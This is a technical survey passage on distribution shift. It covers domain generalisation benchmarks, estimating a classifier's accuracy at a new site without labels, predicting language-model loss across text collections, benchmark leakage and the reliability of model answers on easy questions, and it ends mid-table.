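Domain generalisation means training a model on several sources so that it works on an unseen one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training (ERM) with eight methods designed for it. Their testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, including PACS, VLCS, Terra Incognita and coloured digits. They held out each source in turn, gave every method the same number of attempts to find good settings, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

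Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point, whichever way they chose the settings. ERM averaged 67.0% and the best method 67.2% when settings were chosen on held-out data from the training sources. ERM also beat earlier published results on four of the datasets, which they attribute mainly to a larger network, altered copies of the training pictures and careful tuning. They do not claim that other methods could never do better.

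The result has held up well. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes a later study in which ERM with additional tuning outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. On four of the datasets in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM averaged 59.8% with a ResNet-50, and SAGM, a newer method, averaged 61.9%. ERM also reached 61.9% with a small vision transformer instead.

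Salaudeen and colleagues attribute ERM's success to misspecified benchmarks, and the results on coloured digits offer some support for this view. The table shows Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results when they chose settings using data from the test source, which would not be available in practice.

| Training | Coloured digits | DomainNet (photographs, drawings and other styles) | Average of seven datasets |
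|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.5% | 41.6% | 68.9% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.2% | 36.0% | 69.2% |

Invariant risk minimisation was far better where the spurious correlation reversed and clearly worse on DomainNet, but the two methods' averages were almost equal. This illustrates why Salaudeen and colleagues warn against averaging over datasets. When the settings were chosen using the training sources, both methods scored about 52% on the digits, so a well-specified test set does not make a method useful if nobody can tell which settings to use.

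ERM may also be hard to beat because the spurious features in most of these datasets are hard to remove. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that methods designed to remove a spurious feature do well when it is simple and changes strongly, such as the colour of digits or the backgrounds in Waterbirds. The shifts in DomainBed's other datasets tend to be subtler and involve many features at once. If this is right, a benchmark could contain harmful spurious features even when these methods do no better on it than ERM.

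Benchmarks where out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy are worth keeping because they measure how well a model handles new kinds of input. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, where new kinds of input appear, from correlation shift, where a feature's correlation with the label changes, as colour's does in coloured digits. Most of DomainBed's datasets mainly test diversity shift. A model that has to recognise animals at a new location must cope with new backgrounds and lighting, and its average accuracy there is a fair test of whether it does. This measure is misleading only when someone presents it as evidence that the model ignores spurious features.

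Salaudeen and colleagues recommend also evaluating models on the subsets from OODSelect, which would keep the average while showing some of what it hides. A gain on such a subset would need careful interpretation because, as with ImageNet-A, the choice of examples depends on the mistakes of certain models. A new model could score well partly because it makes different mistakes.

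## Estimating accuracy at a new site without labels

A hospital that wants to use a tumour classifier usually has plenty of its own tissue slides but no labels for them, because labelling takes a pathologist's time. Several methods try to estimate the classifier's accuracy on these slides using only its predictions on them and its known accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

### Agreement in place of accuracy

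Fitting a line that predicts accuracy at the new hospital from accuracy at the old ones normally requires labels from the new hospital. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the line can often be fitted without those labels by using agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same prediction. Measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the right answers.

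"Agreement-on-the-Line" studied hundreds of neural networks and more than 20 distribution shifts. For each pair of networks, it plotted how often the two made the same prediction on the new data against how often they did so on the old data, using the probit scale. Where the networks' accuracies on the new and old data followed a line, their agreement rates did too, and the two lines nearly coincided.

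| New data | Slope: accuracy, agreement | Intercept: accuracy, agreement | R²: accuracy, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946, 0.972 | −0.309, −0.274 | 0.997, 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834, 0.870 | −0.228, −0.239 | 0.995, 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.952, 0.954 | −0.163, −0.121 | 0.998, 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, 0.839 | −0.287, −0.226 | 0.999, 0.996 |
| Camera traps | 0.700, 0.411 | −0.037, −0.094 | 0.738, 0.424 |
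| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.381 | 0.046, 0.075 | 0.263, 0.226 |

This is surprising, because two models can agree by making the same mistake. The match also held for pairs of poor models, so it doesn't occur only because both models are accurate.

### The calculation

Suppose networks A, B and C have ID accuracies of 92%, 90% and 86%, and agree with one another as follows.

| Pair | Agreement on old data | Agreement on new data |
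|---|---|---|
| A and B | 88% | 78% |
| A and C | 84% | 73% |
| B and C | 80% | 68% |

The simpler of two procedures, ALine-S, has three steps:

1. Convert all six agreements to the probit scale.
2. Fit a line through the three pairs. Here the slope is 0.912 and the intercept −0.298.
3. Apply the line to each network's ID accuracy. For A, Φ⁻¹(0.92) is 1.405, and 0.912 · 1.405 − 0.298 = 0.983. Φ(0.983) is 0.837, so A's estimated accuracy on the new data is 83.7%.

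With a positive slope, ALine-S always ranks models in the order of their ID accuracy. The other procedure, ALine-D, can change the order, because it also uses how much each model agrees with the others on the new data. For models i and j, write p for a probit accuracy, q for their probit agreement and a for the fitted slope. If both lines are the same, then

½(pᵢ + pⱼ) on new data = q on new data + a · (½(pᵢ + pⱼ) − q) on old data.

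Every term on the right-hand side is known. Three networks give three such equations for three unknown accuracies, and solving them gives an accuracy of 83.8% for A. With more than three networks, there are more equations than unknowns, and least squares gives the best fit.

ALine-D's average error was 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1, 1.3 on the satellite images and 2.1 on ImageNet-V2. It was 5.0 on the camera traps and 5.5 on Camelyon17, where neither accuracy nor agreement closely followed a line. Someone with only one model can use versions saved during its training in place of other models. Two tests of this gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

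The method failed for models other than neural networks. Linear classifiers, nearest neighbours, random forests and several other families had accuracies on the same line as the neural networks on CIFAR-10 with fog, but their agreements followed lines with a different slope and intercept. A hospital using random forests could therefore see a straight agreement line and still get the wrong estimate.

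### Why the two lines should match

In the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues, a shift that only rescales the class means or the noise multiplies every linear classifier's probit accuracy by the same factor m. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) examines when the shift also multiplies probit agreement by m.

Two classifiers agree on a two-class task when both are right or both are wrong. How often they agree depends on their accuracies and on ρ, the correlation between their scores for inputs of the same class. Suppose both are 84.1% accurate before the shift and m is 0.7, so both are 75.8% accurate after it. The table compares their actual agreement after the shift with the agreement predicted from the accuracy line.

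| ρ | Agreement before | Agreement after | Line's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| 0.4 | 79.0% | 72.0% | 71.4% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 84.1% | 79.3% |

The lines match only when the classifiers are moderately similar. Trained classifiers often are, and Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter explain this by treating each one as a mixture of the best possible classifier and a random direction left over from its starting weights. When the inputs have many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the similarity comes almost entirely from the part the classifiers share. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, ρ is close to x₁x₂/x*², where x₁ and x₂ are the two classifiers' probit accuracies and x* is that of the best classifier. For example, when the best classifier is 94.3% accurate, the two classifiers above have a ρ of about 0.4.

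The range of suitable correlations narrows as the shift grows, so the match is less reliable for large shifts. The match also requires a task on which the best classifier does well, and inputs that vary in many directions. If most of the variation is in a few directions, ρ differs widely from pair to pair. An experiment with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's internal features is consistent with this. On six of 19 artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, accuracies followed a clear line but agreements scattered more (for Gaussian noise, R² was 0.93 for accuracy and 0.78 for agreement). The features of those images varied in fewer directions.

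The experiment also shows that models other than neural networks can produce matching lines, contrary to what the 2022 results had suggested. But the theory covers only linear classifiers with two classes, so for deep networks the match is still mainly an empirical finding. The range of suitable correlations also comes from a numerical search rather than a proof.

Fine-tuned foundation models are a harder case because they start from the same pre-trained weights and train only briefly, which can leave them too similar. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the method still works if the models differ in the right way. Giving each model different random starting weights in its final layer was especially important. They also found that, unlike many image models, the language models they tested, including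 GPT-2, OPT and Llama, followed a single accuracy line despite their different pre-training.

### A threshold on confidence

A classifier normally gives each class a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. Average confidence can serve as an estimate of accuracy, but networks tend to be overconfident on new data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs only one model. If the model is 90% accurate on old data, ATC finds the confidence threshold that 90% of the old inputs exceed. If 78% of the new inputs exceed the same threshold, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 78%.

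ATC can work even when a model relies on a spurious feature. Suppose the feature is misleading in 10% of the old inputs, and the model gets half of those wrong and everything else right. Its error is 5%, so ATC sets the confidence threshold so that 5% of the old inputs fall below it. In the setting that Garg and colleagues analyse, these inputs all belong to the misleading group, because the model is highly confident when the spurious and real features agree. If the misleading group grows to 40% of the new inputs, both the error and the share below the threshold rise to 20%. The estimate stays correct because only the size of the group has changed. If the real feature also becomes weaker, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

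With a DenseNet, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points on new ImageNet test sets and 2.7 points on satellite images. It did much worse when the new images showed unfamiliar kinds of a familiar class, such as dog breeds absent from the training data. On two such datasets, its estimates were off by an average of 11.4 and 18.3 points, though every other method compared did worse.

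In the comparison by Baek and colleagues, ATC's error on ImageNet-V2 was about a point lower than ALine-D's, but its errors on Camelyon17 and the camera traps were about 12 points, more than twice ALine-D's. ATC also tended to fail on models with low OOD accuracy.

### No estimator works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift also determine how the new inputs should be labelled. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier for the new data, and earlier theorems on domain adaptation show that finding that classifier is impossible in general.

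Their example has two kinds of shift that look identical without labels, and a simplified version uses tissue slides. At the old hospital, half the slides show a tumour. Of the tumour slides, 90% are dark, and of the healthy ones, 30% are. A classifier that answers "tumour" for every dark slide is 80% accurate. At the new hospital, 84% of slides are dark. There are at least two possible reasons:

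- Tumours are more common there but look the same as before. Tumours must then make up 90% of slides, and the classifier's accuracy is 88%.
- Dark slides are more common, but a dark slide is as likely to show a tumour as before. The accuracy is then 77%.

The slides and the model's predictions are the same whether the new hospital treats sicker patients or uses a darker stain. An estimator that relies only on these gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 5.5 points in one of them. More unlabelled slides would not help, and someone has to know which case applies.

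### A bound from disagreement

A hospital may care less about a classifier's most likely accuracy than about how low it could be. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, estimate an upper limit on the error. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The critic's predictions represent a possible set of true labels that fits the old data but would make the first classifier often wrong on the new data.

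Write dis_D and dis_D′ for the shares of old and new inputs on which classifier h and critic c disagree. The bound is

err_D′(h) ≤ err_D(h) + dis_D′(h, c) − dis_D(h, c) + a sampling term.

If the critic c were the true labelling rule, the bound would hold with equality apart from the sampling term. The bound assumes that the classifier's error rises from old inputs to new ones by no more than its disagreement with the critic does. Suppose the classifier has an ID error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old inputs and 30% of new ones. Disagreement rises by 28 points, so the error on new inputs is at most 33%, plus 3.4 points for sampling with 10,000 inputs from each source at 99% confidence.

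The older bound of Ben-David and colleagues uses disagreements between every pair of candidate rules, while this one uses only disagreements with the classifier in use. Rosenfeld and Garg also restrict the critic to linear functions of the network's features or output scores, reasoning that the true rule is unlikely to be the worst imaginable. They tested the method on 11 image datasets.

| Method | Average error of the estimate | Cases where the true error was no higher than estimated |
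|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Bound, critic uses all features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Bound, critic uses output scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
| The same, without the sampling term | 8.3 points | 75.6% |

ATC's estimates are closer on average, but it overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases. The table excludes networks trained to make old and new inputs indistinguishable. That training also prevents a critic from separating the two, so the bound's assumption is likely to fail. For these networks, the bound based on output scores held in only 75% of cases.

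The bound also depends on training the critic well, since a critic that misses some of the possible disagreement makes the bound too low. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) that the usual training losses can fail to find the largest disagreement even with unlimited data. Their replacement loss found a larger disagreement in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. An "almost provable" bound can therefore be too optimistic either because its assumption is false or because training missed the largest disagreement.

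### Learners that can decline

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the learner the option of refusing. It receives labelled data from the old source and unlabelled data from the new one, then either rejects the new data or accepts them and returns a classifier. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

- If it accepts, the classifier's error on the new data is at most ε.
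- If the old and new inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

The second condition prevents the learner from always refusing.

Threshold rules on a line illustrate one way to do this. Suppose the old data show that the cut-off is between 4.9 and 5.1. All remaining candidate rules agree outside that interval, so the learner only has to count how many new inputs fall inside it. If very few do, any candidate is safe, however different the new inputs are in other ways. If many do, the learner rejects the new data. For more complicated rules, the learner can compare the averages of products of input features, such as x₁x₂, in the old and new data. If these match closely enough, a polynomial that fits the old data also works on the new data.

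The guarantee holds for any distribution of new inputs, provided that one rule from a known class labels both sources correctly. If even the best rule has a joint error λ on the two sources, the guaranteed error grows in proportion to λ, and Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that this is unavoidable. In the example of dark slides, the joint error depends on labels that the hospital doesn't have.

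The early algorithms could also reject after the slightest change in the input distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives versions that must accept when the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions is small.

Most of the efficient algorithms assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that some such assumption is needed. Without one, rejecting a whole dataset is computationally as hard as deciding which individual inputs to reject, a task believed to be intractable even for linear classifiers. This difficulty disappears for linear classifiers if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before seeing the new data. No one can yet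 use these results to certify a deep network at a real hospital.

### Ten estimators on 29 datasets

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten accuracy estimators using 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets. It counted an estimator as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between its estimates and the models' true accuracies was above 0.7. The agreement method was effective on 20 datasets, ATC on 19, and COTT on 18. COTT compares a model's predictions on the OOD data with the mix of labels in the in-distribution data.

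| New data | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camera traps (Terra Incognita) | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
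| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, the shifts that earlier papers used most. ID accuracy alone, which is not one of the ten methods, ranks models almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2, so the methods' high correlations there are less impressive than they look. On Camelyon17, where a hospital would most want an accuracy estimate, the agreement method tended to rank better models lower.

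The worst results were on groups for which a spurious feature is associated with the wrong label. In a collection of celebrity portraits, for example, most blond people in training are women, and models confidently misclassify blond men. No method was effective on that group. COTT's strongly negative results are probably also due to its expecting the original mix of labels. Every picture in the Waterbirds group shows a waterbird, so a perfect model would give the same answer for all of them, and a method that expects the original mix would wrongly estimate that model's accuracy as low.

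Small or one-sided groups alone do not cause such failures. When Yu and colleagues tested single classes from PACS, which have no strong spurious feature, ATC's correlations were between 0.74 and 0.88.

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, reach a different conclusion about which method is best. They compared 12 measures and favour the nuclear norm, which is high when a model is confident on each input and spreads its predictions over many classes. In ODP-Bench, however, the nuclear norm was effective on only seven datasets, and its correlation on ImageNet-V2 was 0.26. The results depend heavily on the choice of datasets and models. Deng and colleagues also warn that measures of this kind can fail when some classes are far more common than others.

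More recent work uses evidence from outside the model being tested. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a model's own predictions become biased evidence of its accuracy under distribution shift, and adds a foundation model as a second source. This should help most when the foundation model makes different mistakes from the tested model.

### Detecting a failed estimate

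Of these estimators, the agreement method has the most useful built-in check. If the agreements don't follow a line, the accuracies probably don't either, and the hospital should distrust the estimate. The check would have worked on Camelyon17 and the camera traps, but not on CIFAR-10.2, where agreement followed an almost perfect line with the wrong slope and ALine-D's average error was 3.9 points.

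Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter offer some theoretical support for the check. In their model, a classifier that falls below the accuracy line must also shift some pair's agreement off the line. With m = 0.7, a best classifier at 97.7% and the one below the line at 84.1%, this shift is at least 77% as large as the lower classifier's distance from the line. However, a change in the inputs' covariance also moves agreement and could cancel the shift.

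ATC has no comparable check. For the disagreement bound, Rosenfeld and Garg found that how quickly the critic learns gives some indication of whether its features are too restricted, but they call this score imperfect. A learner that can decline to make a prediction gives the clearest warning, though only about changes in the inputs.

No check based on unlabelled data can detect every failure. Any such check would give the same result under both explanations of the dark slides, but labels from the new hospital can distinguish them. A random sample of 100 labelled slides has a margin of 13.6 points, so it would expose an error of 30 points but could not confirm an estimate to within a point or two, or even reliably separate 77% from 88%. About 1,000 labels would be enough to separate those two figures.

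## Language models: predicting loss on one text collection from loss on another

A large language model has no obvious in-distribution (ID) test, whereas a tumour classifier can be tested on more slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data. A language model's pre-training data, the text it learns from before any specialised training, mixes web pages, books, code and forum posts, and many developers don't publish the mix. School mathematics problems could count as ID because the web contains many of them, or as out-of-distribution (OOD) because they are a tiny share of the data. The model may also have trained on the test questions, in which case the test is not held out.

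Researchers therefore often compare a model's performance on several text collections without deciding which are OOD. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) took their approach in *LLMs on the Line* from the work on image classifiers. They had no paired ID and OOD datasets, so they used every combination of held-out text and task instead.

These studies usually measure loss. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and its loss on a text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that did. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.77 corresponds to a perplexity of about 16, the same as guessing uniformly among 16 tokens. For a multiple-choice task, researchers measure the loss on the correct answer, given the question, and ignore the wrong options.

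### The shifted power law

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six text collections. Some of the collections were mostly English web pages, and one was entirely computer code. For a model trained on one collection and tested on something else, they found that

L₁ ≈ K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁|₀.

Here L₀ is the model's loss on its own training collection and L₁ is its loss on the other text or task. E₀ is the lowest value L₀ could reach with unlimited parameters and data, and E₁|₀ is the value L₁ would have for that ideal model. The researchers estimated E₀ and E₁|₀ from separate curves of loss against model size and amount of data, then fitted K, which sets the scale, and κ, which sets the curvature. The power law is called "shifted" because it relates the two losses after subtracting E₀ from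 L₀ and E₁|₀ from L₁.

Take models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and tested on HellaSwag, a task about choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage. The fitted values are K = 0.93, κ = 1.08, E₀ = 1.97 and E₁|₀ = 2.12. For a model with a loss of 2.77 on FineWeb-Edu, the prediction takes four steps:

1. Subtract the floor: 2.77 − 1.97 = 0.80.
2. Raise the result to the power κ: 0.80^1.08 = 0.786.
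3. Multiply by K: 0.93 · 0.786 = 0.73.
4. Add the other floor: 0.73 + 2.12 = 2.85, the predicted loss on HellaSwag.

On HellaSwag the curve is nearly straight, but on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, κ is only 0.36. Lowering the FineWeb-Edu loss from 2.77 to 2.47 lowers the predicted ARC-Easy loss by 0.67, and lowering it again to 2.17 lowers the predicted loss by a further 1.02. The same small gain in pre-training loss therefore reduces ARC-Easy loss more in a good model than in a poor one. When loss on code is predicted from loss on English text, the curve bends the other way, and each further improvement on English reduces the code loss by less.

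The curves also extrapolated well to six models of 3.3 billion parameters, which used 20 times as much computation as the largest model in the fit. A related version of the law can predict a large model's task loss if it were trained on a new collection. It uses one large model and a few small ones trained on the old collection, and eight small ones trained on the new one. The average error was 1.6% of the true loss for HellaSwag and 10.2% for ARC-Easy, compared with 9.2% and 24.8% when assuming that the new collection would give the same task loss as the old one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect the predictions to get worse at larger scales, mainly because the floors are hard to estimate.

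Accuracy is harder to predict than the loss on the correct answers, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. On a difficult multiple-choice task, accuracy can stay at chance while that loss falls steadily. Mayilvahanan and colleagues give the example of a model that never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, although its loss there followed the power law throughout training. Loss is still a useful intermediate step, since Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the relation between task loss and error rate was roughly the same whatever text a model had trained on.

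### What moves the curve

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one architecture and one training recipe. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied these, comparing more than 6,000 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). The models included Transformers from the GPT and Llama families and Mamba, a recurrent model. As with image classifiers, some changes only move a model along the existing curve, while others put it on a new one.

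The size of each effect is the area between the old and new curves, over losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte of text. Changing the pre-training data gave an area of 0.22, and changing the tokeniser gave 0.01. Changes to the architecture, the model size, the optimiser settings and the length of text a model reads at once gave 0.02 each.

The table shows six of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. C4 is a general web collection, and the Pile combines many kinds of text.

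| Training data | Architecture | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 6.25 | 5.33 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 5.96 | 4.46 |

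Changing the architecture shifts HellaSwag loss by at most 0.03, but changing the training data can reverse the ranking of models. Models trained on C4 do much worse on FineWeb-Edu than models trained on FineWeb-Edu, but slightly better on HellaSwag. Loss on one collection is therefore a good guide to loss on another when the models being compared have the same training data, and a poor guide otherwise. CLIP, which was trained on captioned web images, similarly departed from the ImageNet line.

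Even for models trained on the same data, losses match less closely on single tasks than on averages across tasks. The two models trained on FineWeb-Edu have the same loss on that dataset, but their ARC-Easy losses differ by 0.46. One group of public models also did not fall on the expected curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is because those models use the same weights to read tokens and to predict them, but they did not test that explanation.

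Two newer papers support the main finding. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of several sizes, trained with various methods for stretching a limited supply of text, all fell on one curve relating held-out loss to task performance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with equal loss have similar abilities even when their architectures vary at random, as long as the mix of training text stays the same. It adds that the relation is not always predictable, and that on some tasks lower loss does not improve performance.

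### Equal loss, unequal performance after further training

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, produced models with nearly the same pre-training loss but different task performance. They generated text from known probabilities, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained networks until their loss was close to that minimum. Task performance kept improving when training continued after the loss had levelled off, and larger networks did better than smaller ones with the same loss. The researchers also made task performance worse, without raising the loss, by adding a training objective designed to harm it.

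They measured performance after training either the whole network or one new layer on the task. This matters because two models that give identical probabilities to every text must get the same score on any test that uses only those probabilities, but the models can still represent the text differently inside, and further training builds on those representations. As an extreme example, a look-up table that returns the correct probabilities for every text has the lowest possible pre-training loss, yet a new layer trained on its output did worse than one trained on a real network's representations.

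In most of these experiments the task used text from the same distribution as pre-training, so distribution shift did not cause the differences in task performance. Liu and colleagues attribute them to implicit bias. Among networks with equal loss, those that did better on tasks were at flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less.

Artificial text and networks trained almost to perfection are far from ordinary practice, but Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a similar effect in more realistic training. They trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model that differed only in weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step, then fine-tuned each on six reasoning tasks. The usual weight decay of 0.1 gave a pre-training loss of 2.609, lower than the 2.621 with 0.3 and the 2.706 with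 1.0. But after fine-tuning, both versions with higher weight decay were noticeably better than the version with 0.1.

This is compatible with the finding that optimiser settings hardly change the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested their models without fine-tuning and used no weight decay above 0.1. Han and colleagues also found that models with lower pre-training loss still tended to do better after fine-tuning, although each comparison included at most ten models.

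A counterexample involving architecture is harder to explain. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a 64-layer network with a 256-layer network whose layers are half as wide. The shallower network had clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tasks. The deepest networks that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves had 24 layers, so very deep networks may not follow the same curve.

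### Perplexity when the inputs change

A model's perplexity on new text depends on how confident it is as well as on how often it is right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show this for a task with two possible answers. If a model has accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer probability c, its loss is

−a · ln c − (1 − a) · ln(1 − c).

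Selecting for low perplexity can pick the less accurate model. A model with 60% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0.67, while one with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.93, because each of its mistakes has a loss of 4.6.

Loss is most likely to be a misleading guide to accuracy under distribution shift, because training makes a model confident on familiar inputs and it can stay confident on unfamiliar ones. Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer to compute the parity of strings of up to 16 bits and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the training lengths, accuracy rose as loss fell, with a correlation of −0.94. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. Transformers have unusual difficulty extending parity to longer inputs, so a reversal this strong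 may be rare in ordinary text.

Averaging over a long text can also hide a mistake. If a model copies 1,000 tokens and gives one of them a probability of 1%, that token adds only 0.0046 to the average loss, although the copy may now be wrong. Veličković and colleagues prove that if a Transformer from a broad class can confidently copy one string of bits at every length, then for any sufficiently long version there is another string that it copies wrongly at almost the same average loss. They saw the expected pattern in the four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. As a string of zeros got longer, the model became unable to copy a version ending in a one, while its perplexities on the two strings converged.

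### New questions for an old test

Public benchmarks have the separate problem of leakage, where test questions or close copies of them get into the training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for this by rebuilding GSM8k, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, much as Recht and colleagues had rebuilt ImageNet's test set. Human annotators wrote 1,205 new problems without help from a language model. The researchers matched the new set, GSM1k, to the original in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, and kept it private.

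Accuracy fell by up to 8 points on the new problems, but the drop was uneven. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about as well as on the original ones. On the rebuilt image sets, by contrast, almost no model had fallen behind the others.

Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k test questions tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that test questions leaked into the training data, though it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

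A model affected by leakage could still solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of them. Leading models may have done well because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve new problems despite any leakage. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to have filtered the data for that model alone.

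Another approach is to write each question as a program that generates new numbers every time. No one can memorise the answers, but Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the numbers covers only a tiny part of the range of possible problems.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) varies questions for a different purpose, to measure how reliably a model answers easy ones. Its 544 questions cover tasks such as counting objects in a picture, following an arrow or reversing a string. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, usually within a minute or two.

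The researchers asked 18 models each question six times. From the answers, they estimated how often a model would be right on a single try, on all four of four tries at one question, and on all 16 tries at a family of four questions, with four tries at each. The last column of the table is the second of these figures raised to the fourth power, which is how often a model would get a whole family right if its failures on the four questions were independent.

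| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 answers in a family | Expected if failures were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 77.4% |

These five models are right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but get whole families right only 86% of the time on average. Most of this gap comes from small error rates on each question adding up over four questions, rather than from a failure to generalise from one wording to another. The measured scores are only two or three points above the last column. The originals and the variants were also about equally hard, since the top 12 models' accuracy over four tries differed by at most 4.5 points between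 the two.

However, repeated tries at the same question are far from independent. If they were, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 answers right in about 70% of families instead of 92%. Models tend to fail on particular questions, and different models often fail on the same ones. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and made few mistakes on the other three questions. A small change to a question can therefore greatly affect accuracy, but it is hard to predict which changes will.

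About 73% of the wrong answers came from models misreading pictures. In another 8%, a model answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. This resembles relying on a spurious feature, since the familiar wording usually predicts the familiar answer.

The scores don't measure how often these models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Leakage is an unlikely explanation for the results, because the researchers wrote the questions themselves and have kept most of them private.

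### Leaked questions, harder questions and distribution shift

When a language model does worse on new questions than on old ones, the old questions may have leaked into its training data, the new ones may be harder, or the new ones may be of a kind rare in that data. Whether other models or people should also do worse on the new questions depends on the cause.

| Who takes both tests | If old questions leaked | If new questions are harder | If new questions are of an unfamiliar kind |
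|---|---|---|---|
| People | No drop | Drop | Usually no drop |
| Models trained before the old test came out | No drop | Drop | Drop, if their training data also lack that kind |
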